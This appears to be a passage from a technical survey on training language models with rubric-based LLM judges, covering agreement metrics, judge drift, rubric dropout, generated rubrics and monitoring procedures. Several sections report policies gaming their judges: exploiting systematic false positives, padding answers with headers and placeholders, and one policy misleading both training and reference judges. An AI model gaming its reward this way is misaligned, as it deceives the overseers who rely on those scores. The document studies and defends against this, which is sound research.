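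Kappa also depends on how often answers meet a criterion. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers meet the criterion, but only 0.43 if 95% of them do. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and a judge's kappa can fall during training just because the policy has improved.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows how a good average can hide a serious failure. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled the length of 100 chatbot answers with 81.0% accuracy, but it recognized only 14% of the answers that were too long, compared with 70% of those that were too short. Although the conversations and labels were synthetic, a judge with this weakness would be poor at catching the increasingly long answers that rubric training tends to produce.

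For checkers, a reference solution usually stands in for the expert, and it can be wrong too. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, studied spreadsheets edited by AI agents, which a program compares cell by cell with a reference workbook. A judge graded the same spreadsheets against two written rubrics. With a rubric based only on the task and the source workbook, it passed 42.6% of 312 wrong spreadsheets and failed 2.6% of the 190 that the program passed. With a rubric refined by examining an attempted solution, those rates were 29.5% and zero. The judge and its tools were the same both times, so an error rate belongs to a judge and a rubric together. (The second rubric had an advantage, since its writer could see how the reference workbook differed from the original.)

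Hasanbeig and colleagues then looked at rubrics that had changed after three models' attempts exposed problems. AI reviewers examined 19 of these cases and found the reference workbook wrong in 11. The cases came from tasks that already looked suspicious, so the rate across the benchmark is probably much lower. But a checker repeats every error in its reference, so comparing the judge with the checker would count the judge's correct verdicts as wrong wherever the reference has an error.

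### How closely judges match experts

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had nine annotators grade 303 research reports from three commercial AI systems against human-written criteria. The annotators had strong technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in each report's subject. Three judge models graded the same reports. Their agreement with the annotators, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72–0.76 when graders marked each criterion as met or unmet. It fell to 0.53–0.57 when graders could also choose "partially satisfied".

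Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good answers. But part of the drop in macro-F1 comes from adding a third verdict, since random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. Partial credit also has a use in rewards that it doesn't have in evaluations, because graded scores break ties within a group of rollouts.

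The wording of the criteria mattered more than the choice of judge. The three judges' yes-or-no scores differed by less than 0.03 on any one system's reports. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.03, while letting a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 0.2. A developer whose judge agrees poorly with experts should therefore look at the rubric before paying for a larger judge.

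Expert disagreement limits what such figures can show. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement on 101 tasks in law and finance. Two experts and three judge models each graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows each judge's average agreement with the two experts alongside the experts' agreement with each other.

| Grader | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
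|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The better two judges agree with the experts about as often as the experts agree with each other, but a judge worse than the experts could also reach this level of agreement. If two experts agree on 80 of 100 criteria, any yes-or-no verdict on the other 20 matches exactly one of them, so the judge's agreement with the experts averages 10 of those 20 whatever it decides. To reach 80% agreement overall, it needs to match the experts on only 70 of the 80 criteria they agree on, so it could contradict both experts on one in eight of those criteria.

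The figures are also consistent with a judge that is more accurate than the experts. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other on 82% of yes-or-no criteria, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, but that doesn't necessarily make it better than they are. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately on criteria where the experts agree would largely settle whether it is.

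Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge's verdicts with teaching assistants' grading of student answers to four college chemistry questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the teaching assistants on 78.0% of 819 verdicts without examples and 80.7% with five graded examples. Earlier researchers had reached 86.8% by fine-tuning a much smaller language model on graded answers. Fine-tuning suits this task because the same 27 criteria applied to every student. A small model would have much less to learn from in a training set with a new rubric for each prompt.

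### Long answers and agent transcripts

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on longer material. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, pairs 2,458 criteria with research reports averaging 7,100 tokens or coding-agent transcripts averaging 49,400. Two groups of people independently labeled every pair, and the researchers settled disagreements by going back to the evidence.

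The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. A judge that guesses would score 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

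J, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. As a yes-or-no reward, GPT-5.4 would have a J of about 0.79 on coding transcripts, and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.43. Qwen3.5-9B reaches 0.76 on research reports, so a small judge that works well on short answers may lose almost half its J when it reads an agent's full transcript.

These judges look more reliable than those in *PRBench*, but they also had clearer criteria. Peng and colleagues' two groups of annotators had a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.59 for the legal and financial experts in *PRBench*. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that asked for a subjective preference. Many judgments about an interpretation are of this kind.

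The number of criteria a judge scores in each call can also affect its accuracy. When a single call covered four or five criteria for a coding transcript, all six judges tested lost accuracy, often by more than 10 points. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed. Training code often puts a whole rubric into one call to save money, so agreement measured one criterion at a time may not carry over to training.

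### Repeatability isn't accuracy

A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with more than 3,400 expert labels from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional and scientific tasks. The model's kappa with the experts was 0.58. Across eight runs, it gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.94 between runs.

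A majority vote over repeated runs would therefore change few of its verdicts. In Peng and colleagues' tests, voting helped more on long coding transcripts than on research reports, but most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. Adding a different judge may help more, because the mistakes of three of the strongest judges overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts.

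A developer also can't save money by replacing the experts with non-specialists. When Tkachenko and colleagues, who are not specialists, relabeled 367 of the criteria, their kappa with the experts was only 0.28, compared with 0.46 for the GPT-5 mini judge on the same criteria. This subset was evidently harder than average, since the judge also did worse on it than on the full set. But a developer who used the non-expert labels would have measured the judge against labels less accurate than its own.

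### What the rubric leaves out

None of these figures measure the quality of the criteria themselves. An independent expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria in *PRBench*, which suggests that most of them are valid but doesn't show whether they cover everything that matters.

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state the conditions a good follow-up must meet. A language model turned these conditions into rubrics, which the scientists edited. Nine AI agents then each wrote a paper on every topic, and none of the 135 papers met every condition.

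To test the grading, the original authors each read three of the AI-written papers without knowing which agent had written them. Lee and colleagues split these authors' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether any rubric item covered each one and, if so, whether the judge had reached the same verdict.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, if covered | Covered and agreed |
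|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it close to the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The rubrics worked well for the conditions the scientists had stated in advance. On broader scientific quality, the grader caught fewer than half of the scientists' criticisms, and the errors came from both the rubric and the judge. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this point, but the judge gave the paper high marks for comparing its method with several others, even though the comparisons didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

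The numbers are uncertain because they come from a small set of papers. The test also counts only criticisms, so it can reveal faults that the grader missed but not sound work that the grader wrongly criticized, and a grader that rejected everything could score well.

The study also shows how a gate magnifies small inconsistencies. A paper passes only if it passes every required item, so a single changed verdict can reverse its overall grade. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating in all four runs on 94.9% of the items about the scientific goals, but it gave the same overall grade to only 57.7% of papers. GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on individual items (89.7%) but more consistent on overall grades (86.5%), probably because its changed verdicts fell more often on papers that had already failed for other reasons.

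A rubric written by a model adds another source of disagreement. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models twice with the same judge, once using an expert's rubric and once using a generated one. For the best of six generation methods, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43 across four benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of that disagreement must be noise, because strong models' answers are often close in quality. But most of the training runs described so far used generated rubrics, and even a judge that applied them perfectly would still differ from one using an expert's rubric.

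### How much error can training tolerate?

Plesner and colleagues find that training works well enough with noisy judges that cheap ones are adequate. But Egashira and colleagues destroyed a policy's accuracy with a single systematic false positive. The two results are compatible because random errors only weaken the learning signal, while a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors.

Kappa, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy don't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Repeated grading helps a little, because an error that disappears on a second run is random. GPT-5 mini's consistency suggests that few of its errors disappear. Random flips are therefore a poor model of this judge, and experiments that add artificial noise may make real judges look safer than they are.

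Even a recurring error does little harm if it is confined to one prompt, as with the weak unit tests in Zhang's coding experiment. Errors that follow a pattern across prompts are more dangerous. Peng and colleagues found one such pattern when they read the judges' mistakes, which was that the judges often treated partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion. This was also the most common reason for undeserved credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs. The opposite mistake, adding requirements that the criterion doesn't contain, was common too.

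Real judges therefore make some errors like those Egashira and colleagues planted, but in a weaker form, since few real judges accept every answer that contains a particular word. A developer can look for these errors by sorting the judge's false positives by features of the answer, such as length, tone or self-description. If the judge accepts 10% of unmet criteria overall but 60% of those in answers described in their own text as rigorous, the second figure better predicts the effect of training.

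### Does a judge that agrees better train a better policy?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on the medical and scientific prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' study. They trained two small policies with GRPO, changing only how the judge gave its verdicts, and measured the judge's accuracy separately on a fixed set of answers.

One study compared a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer met each criterion with its ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings matched the reference labels less often than the verdicts did in all four settings. Yet policies trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gains were small, and the largest raised the score on ResearchQA, a test of scientific question answering, from 0.557 to 0.589. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, policies trained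 on ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties within a group of rollouts. Agreement is also an imperfect guide because where errors fall can matter more than how many there are. If a judge wrongly credits all eight rollouts with subtracting the background, it makes eight errors but leaves the advantages unchanged. Wrongly crediting only one rollout can do more harm. This difference shows up in selection error, the measure of wrong rankings described earlier, but not in kappa.

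In another comparison, greater agreement did come with greater usefulness. Judges that gave the verdict before explaining it were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and the policies trained with them scored highest in 12 of 16. A wrong explanation can't affect a verdict that comes before it, which may matter most for weak judges.

With yes-or-no verdicts, replacing the weak judge with one almost seven times its size raised the weaker policy's HealthBench score from 0.140 to 0.158 but left the stronger policy's score almost unchanged (0.260 and 0.261). These differences are hard to interpret because no experts took part. Three larger models supplied the reference labels, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained policies. A judge from the same family may share its preferences.

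The evidence for rubrics points more clearly toward agreement, but it comes from a single comparison. Tkachenko and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter policy with two sets of generated rubrics for HealthBench. Rankings from the first set correlated at 0.39 with rankings from the physicians' rubrics, and those from the second at 0.37. On new prompts graded with the physicians' criteria, the policy trained with the first set scored 0.739 and the other scored 0.708. The first policy also scored higher when two other judges graded the same answers, so its lead is less likely to come merely from fitting the judge used in training.

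## How is the judge kept reliable over a long training run?

A judge's accuracy depends on the answers it grades, and training changes those answers. A decline in accuracy caused this way is called judge drift. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of ordinary bad analyses of the half-life data, but 90% of those that contain a false claim that the background was subtracted. If 1% of the bad analyses contain that claim at the start, the judge's false-positive rate is 2.9%. If training raises that share to 40%, the rate becomes 37%, although the judge hasn't changed.

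Picking the answers a judge scores highest exposes the judge's errors, even without training. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python programs and pick the best one without running them. When it chose between two programs, its picks earned 84% of the test score that picks made by running the tests would have earned. When it chose among 32, they earned 73%, because a larger pool contains more bad programs that the judge overrates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, showed no significant decline. Training favors the answers the judge scores highest at every step, and it also makes the overrated ones more common.

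### When the two scores diverge

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far the training judge's scores drifted from a reference judge's during training. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to separate test questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training judge's score had risen to 72%, while the reference score had fallen to about 28%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

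A gap between two judges proves little, since one may simply be stricter. Let Q be the true quality of the answers at some step, and suppose each judge has a constant bias:

- training score = Q + b₁
- reference score = Q + b₂

The two scores then rise and fall together, and the difference between them is always b₁ − b₂. If the scores move in opposite directions, at least one bias must have changed.

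The divergence doesn't show which judge's bias changed. If the reference judge disliked long answers, its score could fall as answers grew, even if they were no worse. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every one hit the length limit. A real loss of quality therefore most likely explains the divergence.

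Agreement between the judges doesn't prove quality either, since one policy described earlier learned to mislead both its training judge and the reference judge.

### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no warning based only on the data training already produces can be guaranteed to work, though such a warning would take less compute than a reference judge. They analyze a fixed checker or judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%.

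The training record shows which answers the judge accepted, but not which of those were correct. Suppose the judge accepts two kinds of answer, X and Y, and one kind is wrong. The record contains the same prompts, answers, rewards and gradients whichever kind it is. A correction that makes X rarer and preserves Y removes errors if X is wrong, but otherwise it removes correct answers. So no method that relies only on the record, including the common penalty for drifting from the original model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

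The proof concerns guarantees, and developers usually know something that the record doesn't contain, such as that a lone bracket is never the answer to a mathematics problem. Signals such as the self-internalization gap can also be useful in practice. But a method that adds no new information about correctness works only if the policy's errors happen to follow the pattern it assumes.

### Changing which criteria count

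Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called rubric dropout, modeled on a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. At each step, the reward ignores a random share of the criteria for each prompt but keeps at least three. This adds no new information, but a shortcut that satisfies a generic criterion, such as "well organized", earns nothing for it whenever the reward omits that criterion.

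All rollouts for a prompt must be scored on the same criteria, or identical answers could get different rewards. For example, if one copy of the half-life answer A were scored without the background criterion and another without the uncertainty criterion, the first would get 0 and the second 0.57. The method requires no extra judging because the judge still grades the whole rubric in one call.

The table gives the average reference score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600.

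| Model size | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. For the largest model in science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. The peaks were similar. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average of the better dropout run. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

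The gains in medicine may be noise. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2%, but the other averaged 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% without dropout. The larger gains in science are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

Dropout is weaker when several criteria reward nearly the same behavior. If the method drops each of three such criteria with a probability of 50%, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It raised the reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. In the other pair of runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

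In a hybrid reward, dropout should apply only to the judge's criteria, because randomly omitting the half-life check would sometimes reward wrong half-lives. Dropout also needs long rubrics. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, but the half-life rubric has four, so dropout could remove only one at a time without going below the three-criterion minimum.

### Writing new criteria during training

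Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add new criteria to the rubric during training, which random omission can't do. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. If the policy began to describe background subtractions that its code never performs, the comparison could produce the criterion "the code performs every correction the text describes".

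The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with human-written rubrics, with and without the new criteria. The new criteria raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 46.4% to 55.0%. When adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the improvement probably reflects a preference for longer answers. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't depend on a judge's taste, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

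*EvoRubrics* goes further and trains the model that writes the rubrics. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, give one base model two small sets of additional weights, one for the policy and one for the rubric generator. At each step, the policy writes four answers to a prompt, the generator writes four rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. The generator's reward has four equal parts:

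- how widely its rubric spreads the answers' scores
- how much its criteria differ from one another
- how closely its rubric resembles a reference rubric written by physicians
- how much the answers improve, by the reference rubric, when the policy revises them using the generated one

Ding and colleagues also tried a version without the reference rubrics. It dropped the third part and measured improvement with the generated rubric. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. MT-Bench scores conversation from 1 to 10, and FollowBench tests whether answers meet all of a prompt's constraints. All columns except MT-Bench are percentages.

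| Rubrics | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed, written by physicians | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Generated, with reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| Generated, without reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the reference, the policy still improved on the test closest to its training data but got worse on the other three, which is consistent with drift in the rubrics. The generator and the policy share a base model, and Ding and colleagues warn that training them together may amplify their shared biases. Each result comes from one run, and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was the judge in both training and evaluation, which weakens the comparison. A frozen generator also beat the physicians' fixed rubrics, so part of the gain comes from using generated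 rubrics, not from updating them.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses a different cause of drift. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt become closer in quality, and broad criteria no longer separate them. The method's criteria generator therefore reads all eight current answers before writing yes-or-no criteria for comparing them. Each criterion scores v(1 − v), where v is the share of answers that meet it, and the generator's reward is the weighted average of these scores. A criterion scores highest when half the answers meet it.

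This formula rewards a criterion for separating the answers in either direction. Three of the four half-life answers subtract the background, so the criterion "subtracts the background" scores 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19. The criterion "does not subtract the background" scores the same but would reverse the ranking. The method therefore adds a second reward, for ranking a set of older answers in their known order. In an ablation, the generator agreed with known preferences 58.1% of the time with both rewards and 56.9% without the ranking reward. Reversal was evidently not a serious problem in that short test, but it might be in a longer one.

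An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with this generator won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.5% for a policy trained with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. In a second round of training, an updated generator improved the policy more than the old one did. This is direct evidence for keeping rubrics current, but it covers only two rounds. Tencent now uses a model trained this way for AI answers in WeChat Search, after a test with real users showed significant gains in search volume and time spent. These gains show that people liked the answers, but they don't measure whether the answers were correct.

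Updating rubrics takes a lot of time and compute. Ding and colleagues measured 26% more training time for online elicitation and 78% more for their own method. DynamicRubric used three times as many GPU hours as training without a reward model. A stricter rubric can also lower the training score even as the policy improves, so measuring progress still requires a fixed rubric.

### Using two judges' disagreement

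A policy that has learned to fool one judge may not fool another. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, use this in a method called RaRE, which scores each answer with two judges in two steps:

1. Each judge rates the answer from 1 to 5, and the method reads the probability it gives to every rating. From these it computes an average and a variance, then weights each judge's average by 1/(1 + variance).
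2. If the two averages differ by more than a set share of the scale, the answer gets the mean reward of the other answers in its group. Its advantage is then zero.

If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4, their averages are 4 and 3. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the combined rating is 3.67. If the second judge were split evenly between 1 and 3 instead, the averages would be two points apart, which is half of the scale's range. The method would drop the answer in medicine, where the limit is 30%.

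Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' study and tested it on HealthBench.

| Training judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
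| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges' scores worked worse than using the better judge alone. Using both helped only after the method dropped the cases where they disagreed. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but a judge from another company ranked RaRE first too.

The result is sensitive to the limit. In a test with Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 prompts, a limit of 30% dropped about 5% of answers and gave a score of 0.330. A limit of 35% dropped 2% and gave 0.273, well below the 0.314 from dropping nothing. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should be worse than dropping none, so variation between training runs probably explains much of this difference. It could also account for some of RaRE's lead. In science, the lead over the best single judge was only 0.412 to 0.406 and wasn't statistically significant across five runs.

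Disagreement between the judges reveals only errors they don't share. If one judge accepts a false claim about the background and the other correctly rejects it, RaRE ignores the answer instead of penalizing it. The method also needs two judge calls for every rollout.

### Correcting the judge with checked answers

A checker can provide what another judge can't, which is information about whether an answer really is correct. Reddy and Karmakar tested this with short programs that apply operations such as "add 1" or "square" to a number. The true reward is the share of eight test inputs on which a program matches a hidden target. The judge is a simple statistical model that predicts this reward from the operations a program contains, without running it. Each round has three steps:

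1. The judge scores 512 sampled programs and selects the top 32.
2. A checker runs the selected programs to find their true rewards.
3. The researchers add these results to the judge's training data and refit it.

With refitting, the true reward of the top selections rose from 0.154 to 0.306 over ten rounds. With a frozen judge, it fell from 0.154 to 0.125, probably by chance, because a frozen judge choosing from fresh samples faces the same task in every round. The benefit of refitting is better established than this fall. In a larger replication with 120 tasks, the true reward was 0.312 with refitting and 0.180 without it.

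No policy changed in those experiments, but Reddy and Karmakar also report a GRPO run that is closer to judge drift. With a frozen reward model, the training reward climbed while the true reward fell by 90%. When they refitted the same model using a 10% stream of executed results, the true reward stayed six times as high as in the frozen run. If both runs began at the same level and the 90% is measured from there, the refitted run still lost about 40%. Refitting with the same number of labels from a language model worked less well, which suggests the benefit came from the executed results and not merely from frequent updates.

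The method of correcting the judge also matters. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small model to predict the true result for Python programs from a language-model judge's score and features of the code. This cut the average error on selected programs from 0.352 to 0.146. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes instead raised the error to 0.397. Rescaling the scores without changing their order reduced the average error by 30%, but it made the most overrated programs more overrated and couldn't change the judge's first choice. None of the methods improved the selections in this test, because the frozen judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of 40 problems.

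Checking answers that the judge selects doesn't always work as well as the small experiments suggest. In the replication, checking 300 programs selected by the judge was more useful than checking 3,000 random ones, but the advantage disappeared with real Python code and a very weak judge. It is therefore safer to check a mixture of selected and random answers, and only the random ones give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

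For semi-verifiable tasks, the main limitation of refitting the judge on executed results is that those results cover only the checkable part. If a task asks for a half-life and an interpretation of it, refitting could even train the judge to predict whether the half-life is right and score the interpretation accordingly. The hybrid reward would then count the half-life twice and the interpretation hardly at all.

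Audits can cover the rest. Moya and colleagues propose checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct, then using those labels to adjust the training updates so that accepted errors become less likely and correct answers more likely. They prove that this correction works at the current policy if it is strong enough to outweigh the reward's pressure toward errors. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend with audits of only some answers. Because the guarantee applies to the current policy, audits have to continue as the policy changes. Auditing interpretations also requires experts.

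### Monitoring the run and deciding when to stop

No study has tested a complete procedure for monitoring hybrid rewards, and an automatic drift alarm that Reddy and Karmakar specified in advance failed its first test. The evidence does support the following steps.

1. **Keep a fixed test.** Set aside prompts that training never uses, along with their full rubrics, and save the policy every 20 steps or so. Don't apply dropout or new criteria to this test.
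2. **Record three scores separately.** At each saved step, record the checker's pass rate, the training judge's score and the score of a reference judge from a different company. A combined score could hide a decline in the interpretation behind a rising pass rate. The extra cost can be modest. If training grades 1,000 answers per step and the reference judge costs 20 times as much per answer, grading 200 answers every 20 steps adds 20% to the judging bill.
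3. **Have experts audit current answers.** Draw a random sample of answers that the training judge has just accepted. With 100 answers in each of two audits, a rise in the error rate from 20% to 30% could easily be chance. With 400 in each, it almost certainly isn't. Experts should also say what is wrong with an answer in their own words, since neither judge will report a fault that the rubric omits.
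4. **Look for a sustained divergence.** On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, Liu and colleagues' margins of error were about 2 points either way, and the reference score in Yang and colleagues' medical run fell by only about 3 points in 360 steps. One low score is therefore not a reason to stop. Comparing the latest score with the best so far is also misleading. Reddy and Karmakar found that this test reports a decline even in curves that rise steadily, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. It is better to compare averages over several consecutive evaluations.
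5. **Stop when the averaged reference score stops rising.** There is no need to wait for it to fall, and a rising training score is no reason to continue. Choose a saved version from near the peak and grade it again on fresh prompts, because its original score was probably lucky too.

If the audits reveal a specific error, the developer can repair the rubric or the judge and resume training, preferably from a version saved before the error spread, because a policy that already makes the error often will quickly exploit any weakness left by the repair. If the reference score falls but the experts find no decline, the reference judge may be at fault, and the developer should replace it before deciding whether to stop.
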